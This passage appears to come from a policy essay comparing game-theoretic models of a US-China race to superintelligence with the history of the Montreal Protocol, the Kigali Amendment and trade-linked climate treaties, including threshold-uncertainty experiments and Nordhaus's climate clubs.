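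The results are just as sensitive to uncertainty. Doubling it, as Roussel and colleagues do in one of their variations, moves the Trust range to 0.8–2.2. They describe this quantity as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so the quantity measures the role of luck in who wins. They also write that the temptation to race peaks when the states are level, but in their formulas it peaks when one state has a modest lead. If the frontrunner would win 79 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, a mutual race is the only stable outcome until the cost reaches 3.1, about twice the figure for level states.

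Pausing in this model is also much milder than the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, because one state still wins, and does so safely. Under the maximum winner's advantage, the other still gets nothing. The model therefore describes an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully. We cannot infer from it whether rivals would accept a treaty that kept everyone from developing superintelligence for decades.

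Both states in the model also fear catastrophe equally. If one of two evenly matched rivals rated the harm from a catastrophe at 10 and the other at 1, the less worried state would race whatever its rival did. The more worried state would pause, with an 18 percent chance of winning.

A government level with its rival would already have stopped if it accepted the 15 percent figure and thought extinction at least nine times as bad as victory is good. Neither Washington nor Beijing has stopped. The most likely explanation is that their leaders put the risk much lower. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing, citing expert letters, American opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI. But that order is no longer in force, and American polls are weak evidence of how Beijing sees the risk.

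### A dilemma, a problem of trust, or a race worth winning?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US policy institute RAND, makes the most careful case that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, c, when AGI arrives. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates.

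Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is larger, it is a coordination game. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so a shared cost of 1 would produce a race, while a cost of 3 would make mutual caution stable. Unlike in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses alone is no safer and never benefits, because a single accelerating country brings the full cost on both.

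Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because both countries can keep collecting returns from ordinary AI. But the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat of later retaliation weakens as AGI gets close.

Other authors see the race as a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, on these assumptions, cooperation is the better strategy because a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also hold that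 mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is constrained too, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence.

A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates how large the risk of catastrophe must be to make a mutual pause stable. In this model, unlike the other two, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. If one side pauses, the other gains by building only when the chance of catastrophe is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. A 10 percent risk is therefore enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough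 if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula omits the harm from losing the race because a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused. That harm matters only if the state doubts that its rival will pause. One reader objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure aging might value winning very highly. If winning were as good as catastrophe is bad, the risk of catastrophe needed to justify pausing would rise to 50 percent.

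The trust camp and the RAND authors mostly agree on the logic but reach different conclusions because they use different numbers. A third group rejects those numbers or would accept the risk. Trump's view is that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that stopping alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they shape its rules and norms, and that they should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

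In an influential 2024 essay on the race, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger is a reason to move fast. He said a healthy American lead would give the United States time to slow down and work on safety at the critical moment, and the strength to oversee an international safety regime. The model of Roussel and colleagues partly supports the claim about slowing down, because in it a frontrunner that is far enough ahead loses little by pausing, although the laggard may keep racing.

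Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the regime afterward, and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence at all. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to American sources. Pethokoukis notes that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion in investment, but a company's plan does not establish what its government wants. If China is not yet racing, it could start in response to an American push to get ahead.

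### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

All three models treat the danger as a known probability. Scher compares the actual situation to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. Developers know they are getting closer, but nobody knows how far away the edge is. Experiments on climate catastrophe suggest that uncertainty about where the danger point lies can by itself destroy cooperation.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that fear of a disaster can replace enforcement if states know exactly where the threshold lies and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. He used a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues had run with students. Six players have €40 each and must pay in a total of €120, or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have left. In a treaty of all six, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five can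 cut their total to €84, which leaves €36 to be paid. The leaver would do no worse by paying the €36 than by risking the loss, but it would then keep only €4 instead of €20, so nobody leaves. In the experiment, the players could not communicate, and five of the ten groups failed to reach €120.

Barrett's theory also predicts that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference, while uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it usually ruins coordination. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the second prediction with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying,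 each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

Ten groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. The other groups knew only a range, from which a computer randomly drew the threshold after they had chosen.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
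| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened to 140–160. In the three wider ranges, only one of the thirty groups reduced its risk, by 7 percent.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted the break from the price of a chip. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying it is worthwhile only if R is below 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8. The break should therefore fall between the 145–155 range, which is 10 chips wide, and the 140–160 range, which is 20. The groups that failed would still have been better off succeeding. Even with the widest range, buying all 200 chips would have left each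 player with €30, while buying none left €16.

The uncertainty is far greater for AI. A margin of about 7 percent on either side of the expected threshold was enough to make these groups fail, while the compute limits proposed for an AI treaty differ by a factor of 10,000. Negotiators could still write a limit into the treaty, but the students also named targets, and most of those facing the widest range broke their pledges. If a state exceeds an agreed limit and no disaster follows, it has not suffered the consequence that was supposed to deter it. Better tests of dangerous abilities could narrow the range, though in the experiment a narrower range helped only once it fell below the dividing line.

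Some differences between the students' game and the AI race make cooperation easier, and others make it harder. When the possible loss is larger, players can cooperate despite a wider range of possible thresholds. Had the penalty been €95, the same formula would have predicted success with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. In Barrett's theory, a disaster with unlimited losses would lead every state to act on its own, as in Safe Harmony. Extinction might seem to be such a disaster, but only to governments that believe it could happen. The AI race also has two decisive states instead of ten players, so neither can assume that others will make up for its shortfall.

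But restraint in AI may not add up the way the players' chips do, because one developer could cross the threshold alone, however careful everyone else had been. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold is too weak a deterrent, states need to create a punishment themselves, such as the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty.

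## Why did nearly every state join the Montreal Protocol?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. On September 16, 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reports that the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

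The basic model of pollution treaties predicts a stable membership of about three states, so something must have changed what states stood to gain or lose. Negotiators used a trade restriction, side payments, a treaty fund and a minimum-participation clause, though they added the fund three years after the original treaty. Because the treaty combined all four, we can't tell from its success alone which of them mattered.

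### From a freeze to a phase-out

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printing of the treaty, contains the original terms. Members had to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent and finally to 50 percent of that level. They only had to freeze their consumption of halons. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a state could not comply by closing its factories and buying abroad. The treaty set a similar limit on production, with some extra allowance for supplying developing countries. It weights each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11.

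| Date | Limit on members | Rule on trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs no higher than in 1986 | – |
| January 1990 | – | No imports of CFCs or halons |
| January 1992 | Halons no higher than in 1986 | Deadline for listing products that contain CFCs or halons, with an import ban to follow |
| January 1993 | – | No exports by developing-country members; any member's exports to outsiders count as its own consumption |
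| July 1993 | CFCs 20 percent below 1986 | – |
| January 1994 | – | Deadline for deciding whether a ban on products made with CFCs or halons is feasible |
| July 1998 | CFCs 50 percent below 1986 | – |

These dates depended on enough states ratifying in time. The treaty would take effect on January 1, 1989, if by then at least 11 states or regional organizations had ratified and they accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. Sixteen states had ratified by the beginning of December 1988, more than the required 11. The consumption requirement was harder to meet, and it meant that no early member would have to cut until most of the market had joined. The European Community and seven of its member states ratified together on December 16, two weeks before the deadline.

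The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified the protocol in 1988, while they were still Cold War rivals. Negotiators had added a clause to accommodate the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. The clause let a state add the output of factories already under construction to its 1986 baseline, if the state finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below 0.5 kilograms per person. But CFCs gave neither superpower a military advantage. So although the treaty shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous product, it does not show whether they would do so when one side might gain more than the other.

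Other clauses limited states' ability to join on easier terms. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state could not join to gain access to trade and opt out of the cuts. A state that joined late immediately had to meet the limits then in force for the original members, unless it qualified for the special treatment of developing countries. The treaty said almost nothing about punishing members that broke their promises, and left the penalties to the first meeting of the parties.

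The Montreal Protocol at first required developed countries to halve their CFC use over a decade, a much deeper cut than the 5 percent average that Kyoto later required. The parties could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The new limits bound every party after six months, including those that had voted against them. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how the parties used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out of the main CFCs in developed countries by 1996. A government that ratified the protocol in 1988 therefore agreed to follow limits that had not yet been set, and members of an AI treaty with a revisable compute threshold would do the same.

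### What outsiders stood to lose

Article 4 of the treaty gave states a reason to join by restricting CFC trade with those that stayed out. From 1990, outsiders could no longer sell CFCs to members, and from 1993, they would have trouble buying them. The 1987 text banned exports to outsiders only for developing-country members. It discouraged other members from exporting to outsiders with an accounting rule. From 1993, they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. If a member made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to an outsider, its consumption would be 70 tonnes in 1992 but 100 in 1993, so the sale would use up part of its allowance. The current wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, replaces these rules with an export ban for all members from 1993.

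The rules on manufactured goods potentially affected much more trade. Members were to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing them from non-members. They were also to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 they decided that restricting this second group was not feasible. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell from a clean circuit board what was used to clean it.

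Members also had to discourage the export of CFC technology to non-members and stop subsidizing the sale of equipment that would help those states make the gases. Technology for recycling CFCs or developing alternatives was exempt.

A state outside the protocol could avoid the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the cuts and the trade rules, and if it had reported its data. The bans therefore applied to states that refused to follow these rules, and a government with some other objection to signing could still trade. But the exemption required compliance with the main schedule of cuts and did not mention the extra time for developing countries. Read literally, it meant that a developing country that stayed out had to make its cuts ten years sooner than one that joined in order to qualify.

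Article 5 gave developing countries this extra time. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. A country with a billion people could therefore use up to 300,000 tonnes a year during the delay. When the delay ended, a country's limits would start from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country well below the ceiling could therefore raise its later allowance by using more CFCs in those three years.

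DeSombre found that some developing countries, particularly the major producers, increased their consumption before their first limits took effect in July 1999. By then China was making 90 percent of the world's halons. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, calls the ten-year delay a cause of instability. A state could be a member for a decade while giving up almost nothing, and nobody could be sure it would start cutting afterward. Developing countries did eventually phase out CFCs.

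### Why did India and China wait?

India and China had not joined by late 1989. According to DeSombre, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world to join before the parties negotiated new terms in London. At the time, analysts expected India and China alone to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. If they stayed out, rising use in Asia could have canceled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

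The trade bans put little pressure on India and China to join because both countries made their own CFCs. A country that only bought the gases had good reason to join, since the members included most of its possible suppliers. India and China could also have sold CFCs to other countries outside the treaty, and DeSombre notes the danger that a separate trading bloc would form there. A small country could then have bought its CFCs from the bloc, and the bans would have put little pressure even on countries that made none.

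Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and ozone ranked low among poor countries' concerns. India and China were being asked to give up cheap chemicals that industrialized countries had used in their own development. The 1987 text let poor countries delay compliance by ten years, but this only postponed the cost. Members also promised to "facilitate" access to alternative technology and to aid, but the text did not specify how much aid there would be or who would pay for it.

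At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching away from the controlled chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. DeSombre credits the fund with making universal participation possible, and the order of events supports that view. Both countries had known about the trade bans since 1987, and the ban on importing CFCs from non-parties had been in force since January 1990, but they joined only after the parties agreed to create the fund.

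In 1991, the parties also agreed on their list of products containing CFCs, so a ban on importing refrigerators and air conditioners from countries outside the treaty was approaching just as the fund began work. China was becoming a large exporter of manufactured goods. The fund and the approaching ban may both have influenced its decision to join, but they came too close together for us to separate their effects by date.

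South Korea is better evidence that the trade restrictions worked. It was also absent from the 1989 membership list and joined in February 1992, about a year before the product ban was due. South Korean companies exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, all of which then contained CFCs or needed them in manufacturing. Losing those markets would have cost the country far more than losing its trade in the gases. Its exports and the timing suggest that trade was the main motive, though this evidence is circumstantial.

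The trade bans and the fund therefore seem to have persuaded different states. The bans threatened countries that needed a foreign supplier of CFCs or foreign customers for their refrigerators. Large producers with their own domestic markets, such as India and China, could do without either for some time, so they had to be paid to join. The threat to the other countries also depended on India and China joining, because otherwise those two could have supplied them.

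### Did each ratification bring in others?

Two statistical studies tested whether governments' decisions to ratify affected one another, and they reached different answers. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, used a probit model, which estimates how a state's characteristics change the probability that it ratifies, and extended it so that one state's choice could depend on the choices of others. If states had stayed out to free ride, each ratification should have made the remaining states less likely to ratify. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out. They also found little evidence that ratification by some states made others more likely to ratify.

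Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which states ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate that ratifications were strategic complements, meaning that each one made others more likely. In the model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. When ratifications are complements, each new member makes joining more attractive, so states join sooner than they would have alone. If they were strategic substitutes, each new member would make staying out more attractive, and states would delay.

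Neither study found that states stayed out because others had joined, which is the point that matters most for the small-coalition theory. The studies disagree about whether states joined because others had, and the difference in their data may explain much of this disagreement. Because every state eventually ratified, a study that records only whether each state had ratified must choose a date when some had not. It then treats a state that ratified a month after that date the same as one that waited ten years. Such a study can easily miss influence that led states to ratify sooner, especially if the date falls before the trade bans had fully taken effect.

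Ratification dates contain more information, but governments may ratify close together because the same event prompted them all. The fund, the first commercial substitutes and stronger evidence about the ozone hole all arrived within a few years of each other. Wagner's model allows for benefits that rise over time, but a sudden change that affects many governments at once can look much like governments influencing one another.

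Even if Wagner's estimate is right, several mechanisms could explain it, most obviously the trade bans. An outsider that sells refrigerators loses little if members buy a tenth of its exports and a great deal if they buy nine-tenths, so each new member raises the cost of staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg found that, in theory, linking trade to a public good can at best create a coordination game of this kind. But each ratification also enlarged the market for substitutes, which gave chemical companies a reason to invest in them and could make them cheaper for the next country. Governments may also have disliked being among the last to join.

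### Would the rich countries have cut anyway?

The richest states may have had reason to cut CFCs even if others did not. Sunstein (2019) notes that acting alone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and more than 3 million deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. In 1988 it estimated that cutting CFCs on its own would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, at a cost of $21 billion. Most of that benefit lay far in the future, but the cuts would still have been worthwhile at a tenth of the estimated benefit.

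In the five-state example, restraint costs a state 5 and returns only 2. By the agency's estimate, the United States would get back more than 300 for every 5 it spent. A state in that position restrains itself whatever the others do, but it still has reason to want a treaty because it also benefits greatly from their cuts. In the same analysis, the agency estimated that the benefit to the United States would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries also met the Montreal limits, with no increase in its own costs. The United States could therefore afford to help pay for other countries' cuts.

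This calculation explains early US support better than it explains universal membership. Poor countries had less money to spend on distant health benefits and more urgent uses for it. The calculation also depends on a government accepting the science. The US government had done so by 1987, even though nobody had yet observed the forecast harm to people.

According to DeSombre, a second explanation, that the treaty asked for little because companies already had substitutes, gets the order of events wrong. DuPont, a major CFC producer, had found other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for further substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed in 1986, during the treaty negotiations. That year an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. By 1988,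 the year after governments adopted the treaty, DuPont and the telecommunications company AT&T were announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses, including electronics and food packaging.

Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies had little reason to develop them until the treaty created customers who would have to buy them. Taxes then narrowed the price gap. The United States taxed CFC-11 at $1.37 per pound in 1990 and $5.35 in 1995, and by the mid-1990s the tax had tripled the price of many controlled chemicals. Substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, but they existed by the time India and China decided to join and may have made that decision easier.

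The third explanation is that international controls served the producers' interests. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and American producers expected strict regulation at home whatever happened abroad. If they had to give up CFCs, they wanted their foreign competitors to do so too. The companies working on substitutes also stood to gain a world market. DuPont and the Alliance called for international controls during the negotiations, so the US government could push for a treaty without fighting its own industry.

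Industry supported the protocol because companies already thought they could not avoid regulation. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans since the 1970s, and Congress was considering further limits. The leading AI companies have no comparable reason to expect strict limits at home, because the US president opposes strong regulation. They also have no substitute for frontier AI to sell.

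Compliance was imperfect even though nearly every state joined. High taxes and differing deadlines created a black market, and smugglers brought cheap CFCs into the United States and Europe, mostly for car air conditioners. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use in the mid-1990s may have come from this trade. Inspectors struggled to stop it because recycled CFCs were legal and looked the same as new ones. Demand fell as old cars were scrapped.

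### What happens when the trade ban comes later?

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. On October 15, 2016, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which adds HFCs to the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the main terms. Developed countries must cut their HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, began with a freeze in 2024 and must cut by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group of hot countries, including India, begins in 2028 and must cut by 85 percent by 2047. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on January 1, 2019.

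The amendment also bans trade in HFCs with states that have not accepted the new limits, even if they belong to the original treaty. This ban required a separate threshold of 70 ratifications, which the parties passed long ago, but it does not start until January 1, 2033. States have therefore been deciding whether to join for ten years with no trade penalty in force.

According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, by mid-November 2026. Russia ratified in 2020, China and India in 2021, and the United States in 2022. The 22 that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Algeria and Ukraine. The United States had refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, which covered HFCs along with other greenhouse gases, but it accepted a binding limit on HFCs alone. American companies again had substitutes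 to sell, while a limit on carbon dioxide would have affected nearly every use of coal, oil and gas.

Wide participation therefore doesn't require a trade ban already in force, at least when the cuts are fairly cheap and a fund helps poor countries. The parties still finance that fund, most recently with $695 million for 2027–2029. It is harder to tell how much the future ban contributed, since a government that expects its companies to export air conditioners in 2033 has reason to join well before then. States were also joining an institution with a thirty-year record, which a new treaty on another subject would lack.

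The amendment has begun to affect behavior. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, though these were mild for many of them. India has no limit to meet until 2028. China's 2024 freeze left room for growth because its baseline is its average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus an allowance equal to 65 percent of its baseline for an older group of refrigerants. The deepest cuts for developing countries come in the 2040s.

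If many of the 22 remaining states ratify shortly before 2033, that will be stronger evidence for the effect of trade bans than anything from the 1990s, because this time the fund and the substitutes will have been in place for years.

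## When do trade restrictions make outsiders join?

Members of a pollution treaty cannot withhold its benefits from a single state, but members of a trade agreement can, as the European Union threatened to do in the steel dispute. Some treaties therefore have members restrain themselves, trade freely with each other, and restrict trade with any state that stays outside.

In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Scott Barrett found that the threat of a trade ban could keep every state in a treaty that would otherwise attract only a few, and that members would then never have to impose the ban. As with Montreal's bans, each new member makes staying out more costly, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game with a tipping point, the number of members beyond which every remaining outsider does better by joining.

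### Five states that also trade

Barrett and Dannenberg added trade to the five-state example. A state still gives up 5 and gets back 2 if it restrains itself, so it gains 3 by free riding instead. But now each state also gets 3 from every partner it trades freely with, and nothing from a partner if the two tax each other's goods.

Under a linked treaty, members tax goods from outsiders, and outsiders tax members' goods in return but trade freely among themselves. Suppose three of five states have joined and a fourth is deciding. If it joins, it gets 8 from the restraint of four states, including its own, and 9 from trade with three partners, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it gets 6 from the others' restraint, 5 from not restraining itself and 3 from trade with the other outsider, for a total of 14, so it joins. If only two states had joined, it would get 12 by joining and 15 by staying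 out, so it would stay out.

| Other states that join | Joining, trade gain 3 | Staying out, trade gain 3 | Joining, trade gain 1 | Staying out, trade gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

In general, the tipping point, meaning the number of other states that must join before a state benefits from joining, is (N − 1)/2 + g/(2t), where N is the number of states, g is the gain from free riding and t is the gain from free trade with one partner. With five states, a free-riding gain of 3 and a trade gain of 3, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/6, or 2.5, so a state joins if at least three others do. If the trade gain is only 1, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/2, or 3.5, so a state joins only if all four others do.

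However valuable trade is, a state gains from joining only if more than half of the other states join. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will therefore stay out, although all five would be better off if they all joined. Linking trade to the agreement also fails unless a state's trade with all its partners is worth more than free riding. In the example, that requires a trade gain of more than 0.75 per partner. With only two states, trade with the one partner would have to be worth more than free riding.

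The results would be more favorable if outsiders could not retaliate. Suppose a state that taxes a partner that cannot retaliate gets 4 from the relationship instead of 3, while the partner loses 1. A state that joined alone would then get 18 (2 from its own restraint and 16 from taxing the other four), compared with 17 if it stayed out. A state would do better by joining whatever the others did, so there would be no tipping point. But if the other four retaliated, the lone member would get only 2.

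### What tariff would a climate club need?

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how large a trade penalty would have to be to make countries join a climate agreement. Each member of his proposed club would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, using a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with each of 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent.

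| Agreed carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Cut in emissions if all join | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All the possible gains at 3% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All the possible gains at 3% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Nearly all the gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At low carbon prices, a small tariff was enough to bring in nearly everyone. At a carbon price of $100, the club mostly failed because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the tariff penalty does not. Each state that stayed out also left fewer members charging the tariff, which made staying out cheaper for the others. At medium tariff rates, requiring a $100 carbon price led to a lower average carbon price worldwide than requiring $50.

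Suppose the agreed price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion from the members' tariffs if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion by taxing the remaining outsiders if it joined, so joining is better by $44.1 billion.

About 70 percent of the change comes from the tariffs the United States would charge others. A large importer that taxes foreign goods pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, so a modest tariff can make it richer at their expense. Members of Nordhaus's club therefore profit from imposing tariffs on nonmembers, at least until so many states have joined that few are left to tax. This makes their threat more believable than most sanctions, which also hurt the country that imposes them.

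Those profits depend on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus acknowledges that his tariff would conflict with current trade law, and proposes "climate amendments" that would permit it and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that governments refrain from raising tariffs only because they expect others to do the same, so a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. They also object that Nordhaus used a computer program to search for stable groups of members. The program could find a club of all 15 regions without showing whether governments would form it if they feared that few others would join.

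Nordhaus also started his model with the countries that had binding limits under Kyoto and set the tariff to zero. Cooperation collapsed in every run. That fits Kyoto's failure to gain new members with real obligations, but the European Union later tightened its emissions limits without such a tariff. The model assumes that each region considers only its own economic gain, so it omits whatever led the EU to do this.

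Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example and warns that it could damage the open trading system. He leaves out payments between members, partly because any division of the gains might tempt some members to form a new majority and take a larger share.

### Does it matter how states decide to link?

To see whether groups would reach the tipping point, Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment with 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five for the payoffs in the first table. In each round, they handed in a red card to exercise restraint or a black one to free ride. The instructions did not mention trade or the environment. Each group played five rounds with the two issues unlinked, then voted four times on whether to link them, playing five more rounds after each vote.

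Under the unilateral rule, a single vote put the whole group in the linked game, and everyone then chose freely between the cards. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes out of five when the trade gain was 3, and four when it was 1. Players who voted for linking had to hand in red cards for the next five rounds. Each of the four main versions had 20 groups.

| Rule and trade gain | Groups that linked after the first vote | Red cards in those groups | Groups that linked after the last vote | Red cards in those groups |
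|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, 3 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, 3 | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, 1 | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, 1 | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The unilateral groups linked sooner but failed more often. With the higher trade gain, 19 of them tried linking at some point and four failed to coordinate. With the lower gain, all 20 tried it and about half failed. After a failed attempt, the group either kept failing or gave up on linking in 15 of 18 cases. Multilateral groups that did not link at first often did so later, and those that linked almost always succeeded.

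The losses from failure cancelled the benefit of trying. In the unilateral groups with the lower trade gain, players earned an average of 11.3 per round before any vote and 10.8 after the first vote, when every group had linked. Full cooperation would have given them 14. Over the whole experiment, the multilateral rule produced higher payoffs than the unilateral one when the trade gain was low. When the gain was high, the two rules produced similar payoffs, because the unilateral groups' failures lowered payoffs about as much as the multilateral groups' slow start did.

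Restraint in the multilateral groups was nearly perfect partly because the rules barred players who voted to link from handing in a black card. It is more informative that so many players eventually chose to bind themselves. In theory, nobody had anything to lose by voting to link, since a player was bound only if enough others were too. Yet in the lower-gain version, a quarter of the groups never linked. Players who never took part in a linked game under this rule mostly expected others to behave the same way with or without the link, while those who had taken part expected more restraint with it.

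In another version, the majority still decided whether to link, but its members could then act as they liked. This version did no better than the unilateral rule. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude in the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, that the multilateral approach needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A shared declaration in favor of trade penalties would therefore not be enough.

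The computer enforced the students' commitments, and no authority can enforce states' commitments in the same way. But states usually have to give notice before withdrawing from a treaty, much as the students had to wait for the next vote. The experiment also assumed that trade would stay free if a group did not link. Governments already in a trade dispute would have less to lose from a failed attempt, but they would also have less trade they could threaten to restrict.

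### Will members carry out the threat?

The penalty for staying out has to be severe, but a severe penalty is less credible because it may also hurt the states that impose it. Barrett adds that governments may see a harsh penalty as illegitimate, particularly if they had no say in the treaty's terms, and may respond with a trade war. The penalty also has to apply to members that break their promises, or states could escape it by joining and then breaking them. Members that expect to face the penalty themselves may weaken the treaty's obligations.

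The Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade with non-members was credible because members gained by carrying it out. Without the bans, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. A carbon treaty would face the problem Montreal's members had with circuit boards. It would need to tax goods based on how they were made, but inspecting a product may not reveal this, because two identical steel beams can come from factories with very different emissions.

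Controls on oil tankers worked for a similar reason. Under MARPOL, the international treaty against pollution from ships, coastal states had reason to turn away tankers that did not meet a new technical standard, since a spill would damage their own shores. Shipowners need access to many ports, so noncompliant tankers became less useful with each country that enforced the standard. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this as another case in which a treaty used a tipping point.

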